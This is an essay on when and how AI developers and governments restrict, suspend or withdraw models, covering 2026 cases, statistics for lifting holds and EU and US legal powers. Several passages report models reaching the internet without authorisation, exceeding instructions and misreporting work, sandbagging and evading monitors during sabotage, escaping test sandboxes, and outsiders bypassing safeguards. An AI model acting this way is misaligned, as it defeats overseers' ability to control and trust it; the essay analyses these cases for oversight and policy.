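Deleting a model removes the risk that somebody will steal its weights or restart it, which remains if the model is only suspended. But deletion also destroys the best evidence about what went wrong, because investigators can no longer run the model. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had deactivated an unreleased model that played a key role in the Hugging Face breach. "Deactivated" could mean suspended or deleted, and researchers could test the model again only if it was suspended.

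### Keeping control, and keeping services running

Nearly all of these measures work only if the developer controls the computers the model runs on. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them and run the model on their own machines. The developer cannot block those users, add a filter or switch the model off, and releasing a safer version does not replace the copies people already have. O'Brien and colleagues consider their restrictions "largely unenforceable" for such models.

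A developer can therefore act on a prediction about an open model only before publishing the weights, when it has no evidence from public use. Chinese companies published the weights of new flagship models nearly every month in 2026, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a Freedom Bunker article hostile to Anthropic. Theft of the weights has much the same effect as publication, so securing them also preserves the developer's ability to respond to later evidence.

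Switching off a service can also harm people who depend on it. If a hospital uses a model to pick out urgent messages from patients and the model stops without warning, staff may miss an emergency. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers arrange a fallback in advance, such as a less capable model or human staff. They also recommend stating in customer contracts that the developer may restrict access.

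The fallback model must be weaker in whatever respect prompted the restriction. For example, if a model was restricted because it was good at hacking, a replacement that is equally good at hacking poses the same danger. The previous version of the model is an obvious choice, but it may share the fault, so a developer should test any fallback for that fault before relying on it.

A good fallback also makes suspension worthwhile at a lower probability of danger. If failing to suspend a dangerous system causes a loss of 100 and suspending a safe one causes a loss of 10, suspension is worthwhile when the probability of danger is above about 9%. If a fallback reduces the loss from suspending a safe system to 2, that threshold falls to about 2%.

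Some early shutdowns happened before many people depended on the model. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because it produced toxic messages, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days because it made things up. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will be less willing to withdraw models that many other products rely on.

### What developers and governments have done

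The main cases so far differ in how much evidence there was and in how severe the measure was.

| Case | Prediction | Evidence | Measure | Length | What people learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | People would mass-produce misleading text | The quality of its writing | Staged release | About nine months | OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | People would use it to attack important software | Its hacking skill in tests | Hold on public release | February to June | A version with hacking requests blocked could go on sale |
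| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Users would get round its safeguards | A report by Amazon researchers | Suspension for all users | 19 days | Weaker models could do what the report described |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | It could attack well-defended systems | Its hacking skill in tests | Advanced hacking functions for selected testers only | No fixed end | OpenAI expected the limits to obstruct some legitimate work |
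| OpenAI's training, August 2026 | Agents would cause another breach | The Hugging Face breach and early tests of Astra | Pause in some advanced training | Two weeks; longer for some runs | Training could restart in steps |
| OpenAI's training, September 2026 | A research model would reach the internet again | One had done so | Pause in training and internal use | 11 days | The automatic stop had failed |
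| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | It would exceed its instructions and misreport its work | Internal tests | Cancelled release | Permanent | Nobody knows how it would have treated the public |
| Anthropic's next models, November 2026 | Safety and security would fall behind capability | No specific incident | Delayed training, a release hold and a 14-day wait | At least six weeks for training | Too early to tell |

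OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early language model, in February 2019. The company feared that people would use it to produce fake news and spam, so it published a small version first, then larger ones in steps, and the full model in November. Starting with the least capable version made sense because nobody can recall published weights. OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse, but this does not prove that the original fear was mistaken. The delay also gave other people time to prepare.

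Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026 because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Freedom Bunker reports that a group from the chat platform Discord gained access to the model on the first day. If so, withholding a model from sale is not enough to keep outsiders from using it.

Anthropic later released the underlying technology in two versions. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the public got Fable 5, which passed hacking and biology queries to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. A few trusted organisations got Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, for defensive security work. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter article, quotes Amodei as writing that Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos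 back from February to June.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Three days after Fable 5's release, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign staff, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. An American official confirmed that the Commerce Department had issued the order, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

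The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model had identified several software flaws and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that weaker models already on the market could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the demonstration code.

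If Anthropic is right, suspending Fable 5 prevented little of the harm described in the report, because anyone could have used another model instead. The avoidable loss M in the threshold formula would then be small, however well the technique worked. A ban on foreigners also fit the danger poorly, since an American criminal could have used the same technique.

But Anthropic tested only one reported technique, and it finished those tests after the order. On 12 June, officials may not have known whether a similar technique would expose skills that only Mythos-class models had. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic itself expected that somebody would eventually find a technique that defeated a model's safeguards much more broadly. This uncertainty could justify a brief suspension while the government and the company compared Fable 5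 with other models, but it is a much weaker reason to keep the service off after that comparison.

Anthropic objected that applying the same standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It has since begun work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale for judging how serious such a technique is. The proposed criteria are how much the technique adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it makes possible, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could obtain it. The Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's comparison is correct.

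The suspension also tested Anthropic's fallback. According to AM.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026), an Estonian report, new sessions in Anthropic's products switched to the user's default model or to Opus 4.8. Sessions already running on Fable 5 failed, as did requests to it from other companies' software, and Anthropic advised those companies to move to another model. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few companies could have come to depend on it.

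### Restrictions on OpenAI's models

OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra's most advanced hacking functions but released the rest of the model. When OpenAI tested attempts to get round its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Partly because Astra did not refuse the remaining 8.5%, OpenAI also used filters and limited who could use these functions.

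OpenAI also added a monitor that can stop a single task when it detects possibly unauthorised behaviour. In ChatGPT and the company's coding tool, the user may be able to review the action and let the task continue. For customers who connect their own software to the model, the task stops. Stopping one task is much milder than suspending the service, but it can still interrupt legitimate work, especially long tasks.

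After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI restarted its training in steps, which let it resume some work without treating every run as equally safe. It first allowed smaller-scale work under stricter controls, then restarted its largest paused run on 28 August. On 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experiments.

The September pause showed that OpenAI could fail to stop a model quickly. A person began reviewing the research model's unauthorised internet access three minutes after the monitoring system flagged it, but the run continued for about two and a half hours, according to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026), a Brazilian report. Staff were confused because an automatic stop that OpenAI expected had not happened. A developer cannot assume that a suspension will take minutes if it has never tested its off-switch.

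O'Brien and colleagues recommend both automatic and manual triggers. Automatic triggers are useful when a failure could spread faster than people can react, and a person may notice something the automatic system misses. In September a person was already reviewing the incident, but the run still continued for more than two hours. OpenAI therefore also needed a rule on when the reviewer should stop the run without waiting for the automatic system.

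GPT-6.1 Astra shows why a developer may abandon a model instead of repairing it. It was less "lazy" than its predecessor, meaning less inclined to give up when a task became difficult, but it was worse at staying within its instructions. Saachi Jain described a trade-off between these qualities, so training the model to be more cautious might have made it lazy again. Mint reported that OpenAI chose to work on the safety of future models, which it expected to be more capable anyway. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra within two months, so users probably lost little when it abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra.

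### Anthropic's measures of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. According to the Associated Press, he said that no security incident or specific concern had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if progress was unsatisfactory. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters for detecting misuse.

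The third measure restricts internal use. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research to make future models more capable. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the wait as a small first step towards preventing AI from improving itself without human guidance. The wait gives people time to study each new model before using it to build the next one. Safety research is exempt, so they can use the model itself in that study.

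A delay is of little use unless the developer uses the time to learn or repair something. Scripps News reports that Anthropic is moving technical staff to safety and security work and building computing systems that better protect its weights from theft. This gives the delay a clearer purpose than waiting for general reassurance. The delay's effective length is less certain. Profil's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*, a Russian report, says that smaller-scale work continues and will recover part of the lost time, though far from all of it.

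Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when training starts. In October, Anthropic disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its prospectus for investors, and only later presented it as an example of slowing down for safety. The newsletter accepts that the company moved the date, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Its stronger objection is that Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment are good enough. Without a published test, outsiders cannot tell whether training resumed because the work succeeded or because the company ran out of patience.

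### Setting the conditions for lifting a restriction

A developer should write down the conditions for lifting a restriction before it sees the results of the repair. Otherwise it can keep testing until the model happens to pass. Suppose a model is still dangerous but has a 10% chance of passing each test by luck. If the developer runs seven independent tests and lifts the hold after the first pass, the model has about a 52% chance of getting through:

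1 − 0.9^7 ≈ 0.52

Written conditions also protect the developer and its users from a hold that continues only because nobody wants responsibility for ending it. For example, the developer might lift a hold on a model like GPT-6.1 Astra only if the model misreports its work in fewer than 10 of 10,000 new tasks and an outside evaluator reproduces the result. The conditions should also include a date by which the developer must either lift the hold or justify extending it.

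The rarer a fault is, the more test runs a developer needs to check that a repair worked. If a model misbehaved once in 200 runs before the repair, it has a 37% chance of completing another 200 without misbehaving even if the repair did nothing. By the 3/n rule, the developer needs about 600 clean runs to reduce that chance to 5%.

A clean test result can also mean that the developer has hidden the fault from the test without removing it. To check for this, the developer can divide its test scenarios into two sets before starting the repair and use only one to train the model. Suppose the model failed 20% of the scenarios in each set before the repair. If the failure rate falls to zero in the training set but only to 15% in the other, the model has mostly learned to pass the training scenarios. The two sets should differ in more than wording, or the model may pass both by recognising the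 same kind of situation.

Anthropic's repair of Fable 5 illustrates the difference. Its new filter blocks the technique from the Amazon report in more than 99% of cases, which is good evidence that this technique no longer works but does not measure how many others would. Researchers from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tested the safeguards, and Anthropic reports that they found them extraordinarily strong. Anthropic also invited outside security researchers to submit further techniques. These steps provide broader evidence than the 99% figure. The new filter also blocks more harmless coding requests.

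A repair is harder to confirm when the model may be able to hide its behaviour. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes evaded the company's monitors while carrying out sabotage. OpenAI had mostly instructed the model to do this, so the results do not show that Astra hides misbehaviour by choice. But fewer alerts could result from either better behaviour or better concealment. Before lifting a restriction, a developer should also check records of what the model did, such as the files it changed and the systems it contacted.

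The company that imposed a restriction has an interest in finding that its repair worked. Before OpenAI resumed training in October, it gave teams of agents code and hints from its researchers and had them try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found flaws that the company did not know about, and it then fixed them. This is better evidence than a repeat of the original incident, because the agents were looking for new ways out. METR and Redwood Research, another safety evaluator, had separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reported that the two evaluators had not verified this.

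### Returning in stages

The US government lifted its restrictions on Anthropic's models in stages. It first let certain trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on standards and releases, and to report malicious activity. These continuing duties would help the government respond to a new problem, but they are not evidence that Anthropic had fixed the original one.

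The 3/n rule also gives a way to decide how quickly to expand access after n uses without a failure. If the next stage has k times as many uses, the expected number of failures at the 95% upper bound is:

(3/n) × kn = 3k

A stage ten times as large as the clean record so far could therefore produce up to about 30 failures. A developer might accept that many false reports about minor tasks, because it can find and correct them, but it should not accept that many attacks on other companies. Doubling access at each stage lowers the figure to 6, which would still be too many if one failure could cause a catastrophe.

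This calculation also assumes that later users resemble earlier ones. Trusted security teams are good first users because they can report faults and are unlikely to misuse the model. For the same reason, a clean record among them is weak evidence of what criminals could do with it. Before opening the model to everyone, the developer needs separate tests in which people try to misuse it.

### Why it is hard to tell whether a restriction was right

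A developer that holds back a system never sees what the system would have done in public. Statisticians call this the *selective labels problem*. A judge who refuses bail likewise never learns whether the defendant would have committed a crime if released. The outcome data cover only the people or systems that someone considered safe enough to release.

In the earlier invented example, a test flags 9 dangerous systems and 49.5 harmless ones out of 1,000. If the developer holds all the flagged systems and releases the rest, it will eventually discover the one dangerous system that passed. It can then measure how often released systems cause harm, but it cannot tell how many of the 58.5 held systems were harmless, because it never released them.

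Releasing a system after a hold does not show whether the hold was needed if the system or the software around it changed in the meantime. Fable 5, for example, returned to the public after its suspension with a new filter, so its later behaviour cannot show what the original version would have done. In other cases, outsiders have used a delay to repair their software. If nothing bad happens after such a release, the danger may have been imaginary, or the precautions may have worked.

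One partial remedy is simulation, in which a developer replays past tasks with a model it has held back and counts how often the model misbehaves. OpenAI replayed coding tasks to compare GPT-6.1 Astra with Sol, and the same method could estimate how often Astra would have exceeded its instructions. Simulation works best for ordinary faults that appear in past tasks, and it cannot show how people would have changed their requests once they had a new model.

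A limited release shows how systems behave in real use. To measure false alarms, a developer would have to include some systems that failed its test, ideally chosen at random. A court ruling did something similar for people when it forced New York to move the Baxstrom patients out of secure hospitals. Deliberately releasing a model that might help somebody make a weapon would be indefensible. But a developer could let informed volunteers use a model that sometimes misreports its work, on tasks where they can check the results and the model cannot affect anyone else.

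Reviewers can sometimes check a prediction of harm against other developers' models that are already available, without waiting for a new release. When the government acted against Fable 5, the weaker models that could reproduce the Amazon findings were already available. Serious harm caused by people using those models in the same way would have strengthened the case for the suspension, and the absence of such harm would have weakened it. The comparison covers only skills that the models share, so it cannot show how dangerous Fable 5's stronger skills would have been without safeguards.

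Developers can also score their predictions about the systems they do release, but serious incidents are too rare for this to work quickly. Suppose a developer gives each of 20 released systems a 5% chance of causing one. If that estimate is right and the systems are independent, there is a 36% chance that none of them will. If the true probability is 1%, that chance rises to 82%. A record with no incidents would therefore do little to show whether the developer had exaggerated the danger.

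Predictions about common faults are easier to score, because a developer can compare a predicted rate with thousands of real conversations, as OpenAI did in its ChatGPT study. But a good score on released systems does not show that the developer is equally good at judging the ones it considers too dangerous to release, which may have unfamiliar skills or behave differently under test. A developer can partly address this by recording a numerical prediction for every system before deciding whether to release it. If it holds a system back and later releases it in a limited trial, it can compare the result with a prediction it can no longer revise.

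## Who may decide, and under what rules

The developer of an AI system usually knows the most about it and gains the most from releasing it. The developer also controls much of what outsiders learn. METR studied how quickly Anthropic was improving its models, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, according to Freedom Bunker. The public therefore had to take much of METR's conclusion on trust.

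The threshold formula shows how far a developer's interests could distort its decision. In the invented example, withdrawing a harmless system causes a loss of 30 and leaving a dangerous one alone causes a loss of 100, so the threshold for withdrawal is a 23% probability that the system is dangerous. Suppose the developer bears all of the first loss but only 20 of the second, because the rest falls on outsiders. If it counts only its own losses, it will withdraw the system only above 30/(30 + 20), or 60%. When the probability is between 23% and 60%, it will keep selling a system that should be withdrawn.

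An official may have the opposite bias. Someone who expects to be blamed for a whole disaster (100) but feels only a tenth of the loss from a needless restriction (3) will want to withdraw the system whenever the probability of disaster is above 3%. But political pressure can make officials too lenient. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that President Trump threatened the EU with "a very big price" after it announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law.

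Outside authorities also have fewer experts. The EU unit that evaluates advanced models had 36 staff shortly before its new powers were due to begin (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Anthropic alone has moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others, according to *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (Mynavi News, 2026).

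Legal liability can bring a developer's interests closer to everyone else's. If courts made the developer in the example pay for 60 of the 100, its threshold would fall from 60% to 33%. That is still too high, so liability reduces the need for an outside decision-maker but doesn't remove it.

### Rules written before the results

An *if-then commitment* is a developer's promise to put certain safeguards in place or hold a model back if the model turns out to have a specified dangerous capability. The developer makes the promise before knowing which model will trigger it. Suppose the rule sets a limit of 30% on a hacking test, and a new model scores 32%. Anyone who knows the rule and the score can see that the model has crossed the limit. Without a rule set in advance, staff who have spent months on the model could argue that the limit should be 35%.

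METR introduced the idea of a company safety framework built on such rules in 2023, and a developer piloted the first one that September. METR counted twelve such frameworks in its review, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The best-known frameworks differ in what they require a developer to do after a given test result.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main levels. A model rated High could make existing ways of causing severe harm much easier, and one rated Critical could open up new ones. A High rating requires safeguards before release, while a Critical rating also requires them during development. The possibility that GPT-6 Astra was Critical therefore affected OpenAI's internal work as well as its launch plans.

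Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels" and uses early-warning tests that should raise an alert before a model reaches one. In the first version, published in 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to repeat the tests each time the effective computing power used to train a model had grown sixfold, and after every three months of further training. The alert has to come early enough that a model which passes one round of tests cannot reach a critical level before the next. If progress speeds up, Google DeepMind must test more often or set the alert to trigger at a lower level of capability.

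In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its framework's promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company delayed training nine months later, but the delay was voluntary, so nobody could have enforced it.

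Holden Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defends frameworks that are open to revision. He compares if-then commitments to the rough first version of a product, which a company releases early and improves as it learns. He accepts that the commitments are often vague and poorly justified. But rigorous methods could take decades to develop, so he suggests that critics look instead at how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they resolve the main open questions.

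OpenAI's experience supports him, because the company had to rewrite its rules after the summer of 2026. It did so after an unreleased model reached outside systems during a test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). But Anthropic's experience shows that a company free to improve its rules can also drop one when it becomes inconvenient. A developer could limit this problem by applying stricter rules at once, but looser ones only to models it has not yet begun to test.

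Some frameworks also call for a *safety case*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Since 2025, Google DeepMind's framework has required one before general release of a model that has reached a critical level. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, but under a voluntary framework the developer also judges whether it has met that burden.

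Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, announced that OpenAI would work with Congress on mandatory national safety requirements that depend on a model's capabilities, and would support state laws in the meantime. Such requirements can work only if their prerequisites are met first. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on an earlier OpenAI plan, argues that the obligations listed in the plan are steps in a sequence, with prerequisites that the plan leaves unstated. For example, an agency cannot fairly block a model for failing a severe-risk test until it has a test it trusts and the staff to run it.

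### What the law allows on a prediction alone

The EU has the clearest legal power to stop a model before it has done harm. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The Commission can act on a prediction because the Act defines systemic risk to include reasonably foreseeable effects as well as actual ones.

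The European Commission can begin by testing the model itself. Under *Article 92*, in the Commission's online edition of the AI Act, its AI Office may evaluate a model if the developer's information is not enough to show compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. A separate regulation, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), lets the Commission demand the same access as the developer's own employees, including access to the weights. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would reveal how officials are testing the model. This makes it harder for a developer to prepare a model for the official tests, though the model may still recognise them as tests.

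*Article 93*, in the European Commission's edition, gives the Commission the power to stop a model. The Commission may ask a developer to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk. It may also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, but the test for these more severe measures is vaguer, since the request need only be "necessary and appropriate". The general EU principle of proportionality should prevent the Commission from requesting withdrawal when a filter would be enough, but a developer would have to rely on that principle because the article sets no standard of evidence for withdrawal.

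A developer that ignores a request under Article 93 can be fined. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with an annual turnover of €50 billion, the maximum is €1.5 billion. A developer that expected to earn more than this by staying on the market might be tempted to ignore the request and pay the fine.

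In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens proceedings for a fine. It must find that there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest the Act protects, and that the developer appears to have broken the Act. Predicted danger is therefore not enough if the developer has followed every rule. But the Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so releasing a dangerous model with weak safeguards could itself be a violation.

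The EU can keep a model off the market, or withdraw or recall it from the market, but these powers would not clearly let the Commission stop a training run or the use of an unreleased model inside a company, where many of the incidents of 2026 began. OpenAI's compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers some internal use, but only for the risk that a model will get around human oversight.

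American state laws mostly require developers to disclose information. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as transparency bills, all of which Anthropic supported. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, California and New York require developers to test their models and to publish a summary of the results, a safety framework and reports on each model's risks. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Such laws can reveal that a developer ignored its own test results, but they do not give officials a general power to keep a model off the market.

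The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary, so no court can enforce it. Amodei says it recommends steps similar to Anthropic's practice of having outside evaluators work inside the company.

| Instrument | Can it stop a model? | What officials must show |
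|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Yes, by having the developer restrict, withdraw or recall it | That the measure is necessary and appropriate |
| EU emergency order | Yes, by keeping it off the market | Urgent risk of serious damage, and an apparent violation of the Act |
| State laws in California and New York; Illinois's SB 315 | No; they concern disclosure | Nothing about the model's danger |
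| White House accord | No; it relies on voluntary controls and audits | Nothing |

The American government can still stop a model by other means, as the Commerce Department's order about Claude Fable 5 showed. An official who has no power designed for dangerous AI may use one designed for something else, and its limits and procedures may not suit the danger.

### Amodei's five principles for legislation

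In June 2026, Amodei called for mandatory tests of advanced models and a government agency that could block or withdraw dangerous ones. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he wanted the tests to cover hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and the automation of AI research. On 30 November he set out five principles for a law:

1. A company must assess the risks whenever it starts to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and must disclose serious incidents.
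2. Government agencies, or outside testers they license, must test frontier models. The government may block both public releases and internal training or use if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
3. Every frontier company must give outside evaluators roughly the same access as its employees.
4. A company must wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before it uses a much more capable model to improve future models.
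5. An agency sets capability thresholds, and blocks the training or deployment of any model that crosses one without the required safety and security measures.

The second and fifth principles both allow the government to stop a model. Under the second, officials would have to show that the particular model presents an unacceptable risk. The fifth is an if-then commitment with the force of law, so officials would need to show only that the model has crossed a capability threshold and that a required safeguard is missing. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) notes that this commitment would apply even when the danger is not imminent.

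The fifth principle is easier to apply because testers can measure a model's dangerous skills much better than how often it will use them. But applying it still requires someone to know which safeguards are sufficient, and Westover doubts that anyone does. He and his colleague Nathan Sheffield warned that companies could continue dangerous work "with a stamp of approval", according to Common Dreams. If they are right, a law built on these principles could reassure the public without making AI safer.

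Other critics think the plan is too weak. Andrew Yoon, who leads research at the nonprofit CivAI, said nothing in it would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically. The fourth principle limits how soon a company can use one model to improve the next, but not how much better the next one may be. Amodei's principles would also allow the superhuman AI that Casar and Sanders want to ban, if its developer met the required standards.

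Charlie Bullock, of the policy group LawAI, agrees with much of the plan but doubts that Anthropic will fight for it. He points out that the only federal bill the company has supported would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only when catastrophic harm was imminent. That blocking power is much narrower than the fifth principle. Amodei has said that passing as much of the plan as possible will be one of his top priorities as chief executive, and Anthropic's response to a strong bill would be a fair test of whether it is.

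Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, argues that the regulator is the single point of failure in Amodei's plan. He says Amodei writes at length about keeping AI under control but not about controlling the officials who could shut it down. Amodei does ask that decisions to block a model follow a "well-defined administrative process", to avoid arbitrary and secret judgements, as Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. This answers Le Pogam's objection only if the law defines the process, and the principle does not specify what evidence officials would need or how a developer could appeal.

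Le Pogam also fears that large companies would write rules that keep out smaller ones. A critic quoted by Hot Air makes a similar complaint about draft legislation that Anthropic circulated in Congress. The draft defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^25 calculations, although today's leading models use about 10^27, a hundred times as many. Anthropic's June framework used the same figure, but covered only developers that also earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Those financial conditions would exempt most small companies, but a bill that used only the computing threshold would not.

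Hot Air, which is openly hostile to Anthropic, also alleges that the outside auditors would be Anthropic's allies, because the company and the AI safety movement share funders and personal ties. Lawmakers can guard against conflicts of interest whether or not the allegation is true. When the European Commission appoints an outside expert to evaluate a model, it must consider any shared ownership, management or staff, and any contracts between the expert and any AI provider in at least the previous 12 months. The expert must declare their interests, and the developer can object to the choice.

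Even independent evaluators may get too little information. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give evaluators the same access as employees. Zvi welcomes this but reports that neither company has fully kept its promise, partly because each has trade secrets to protect. He also worries that a reluctant company could write a risk report that satisfies the law and reveals nothing. He thinks Anthropic already has one framework written for California's law and another that it actually follows. An agency that could run its own tests would depend less on such reports.

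American law would not bind Chinese developers, so a waiting period could reduce the American lead over China. Amodei says this lead is usually at most 6 to 12 months, and a wait of two to three months would be between a sixth and a half of that. The actual loss would probably be smaller for any one model, because people could continue their research without it, but the wait would apply again to each major new model. To protect the lead, Amodei's plan also relies on restricting China's access to chips and foreign data centres, and on making American models harder to steal or copy.

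### A fair procedure for the developer

A fair procedure protects the developer from a mistaken order. It can also improve the decision, because the developer often has the evidence that would reveal the mistake. European law already requires some elements of such a procedure. *Article 94* of the AI Act, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces it, gives developers of general-purpose models the procedural rights in an older product-safety law, *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019). Officials must state the exact grounds for an order, send it to the developer without delay and explain how to challenge it. Before they issue the order, they must normally give the developer at least 10 working days to respond.

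To respond properly, the developer needs to see the test scenarios, the instructions and tools the model had, the transcripts and the grading method, because a change in any of these can alter the result severalfold. A developer that can repeat the test may find that one unclear sentence caused the behaviour. But it could also train the model to pass the scenarios it receives, so the agency should keep a second set private to check any repair.

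Some evidence, such as a technique for defeating a model's safeguards, is too dangerous to share widely. The EU's rules for fines offer a solution by letting a company's outside lawyers and technical experts see confidential documents on condition that they don't pass them on. The company also gets at least 21 days to reply to the Commission's preliminary findings. These detailed rules don't cover orders to withdraw a model, even though withdrawal could hurt a developer more than a fine. A developer facing withdrawal could still ask to see its file, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone that right. Lawmakers could avoid a dispute by extending the rules for fines to withdrawals.

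The standard of proof should rise with the severity of the measure. It says how sure officials must be that the probability of danger is above the action threshold. A scheme of this kind might look like this:

| Measure | How sure officials must be that the threshold is passed | When the developer is heard | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency hold | Reasonable grounds to believe it | Within days after the order | 14 days |
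| Longer hold, or limits on use | More likely than not | Before the order | Three months, then review |
| Permanent withdrawal | Clear and convincing evidence, and no milder measure would work | Before the order, with access to the whole file | Until the developer proves a repair |
| Deletion of the weights | The same, and secure storage would not contain the danger | Before a court | Permanent, so only after any appeal |

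The earlier example with an uncertain base rate shows what difference the standard of proof makes. A flagged system was 1.8%, 15% or 49% likely to be dangerous, depending on which of three equally likely base rates was correct. All three figures are above the 1% threshold for a brief hold, so officials could meet any standard of proof for a hold. Only the 49% figure is above the 23% threshold for withdrawal, so the chance of passing that threshold is one in three, and officials could not meet even a more-likely-than-not standard.

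But with the average base rate, the probability was 27%, above the threshold. A flag is also evidence that dangerous systems are common. Allowing for this raises the one-in-three chance to about 46%, which still falls short of "more likely than not". The standard of proof would therefore block a withdrawal even though it has a lower expected loss than doing nothing. This protection for the developer is acceptable only because officials can hold the system while they look for better evidence.

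Emergency orders need an expiry date because officials issue them before hearing the other side. After an urgent order, European law requires a hearing as soon as possible and a prompt review, but the Commission's emergency power over AI models has no fixed time limit. Under a 14-day limit, the order that led to the 19-day suspension of Claude Fable 5 would have lapsed on 26 June unless officials had justified extending it. To justify an extension, they would have had to answer Anthropic's finding about weaker models. To prevent endless renewals, the law could forbid a second emergency order based on the same evidence.

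A government could also compensate a developer for part of the loss from a mistaken order. If the agency had to pay half of the 30 in the example, an official who counted only the agency's losses would withdraw the system at probabilities above 15/115, or 13%, instead of 3%. Too large a payment could make a small agency afraid to act, so the money might have to come partly from a fund that all developers pay into.

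The developer should be able to appeal to somebody outside the agency. In the EU, the Court of Justice can review all the Commission's decisions under the AI Act, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*. An appeal there does not automatically suspend the decision, which is sensible when the danger is urgent. But a model can become obsolete within months, so winning an appeal after two years may not help the developer. Courts would need a fast procedure for these cases, with technical advisers who work for neither side.

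When an agency restricts or shuts down a model, it should publish its reasons, including the predicted behaviour, the estimated probability, the milder measures it rejected and the conditions for lifting the order. It can leave out details that would help an attacker. Published reasons let other developers learn what the agency will accept, and let researchers check its predictions later. Developers have a strong incentive to challenge a needless restriction, but the people whom a dangerous model might harm usually don't know that a decision is being made. The agency should therefore also publish its reasons when it investigates a model and decides not to act.
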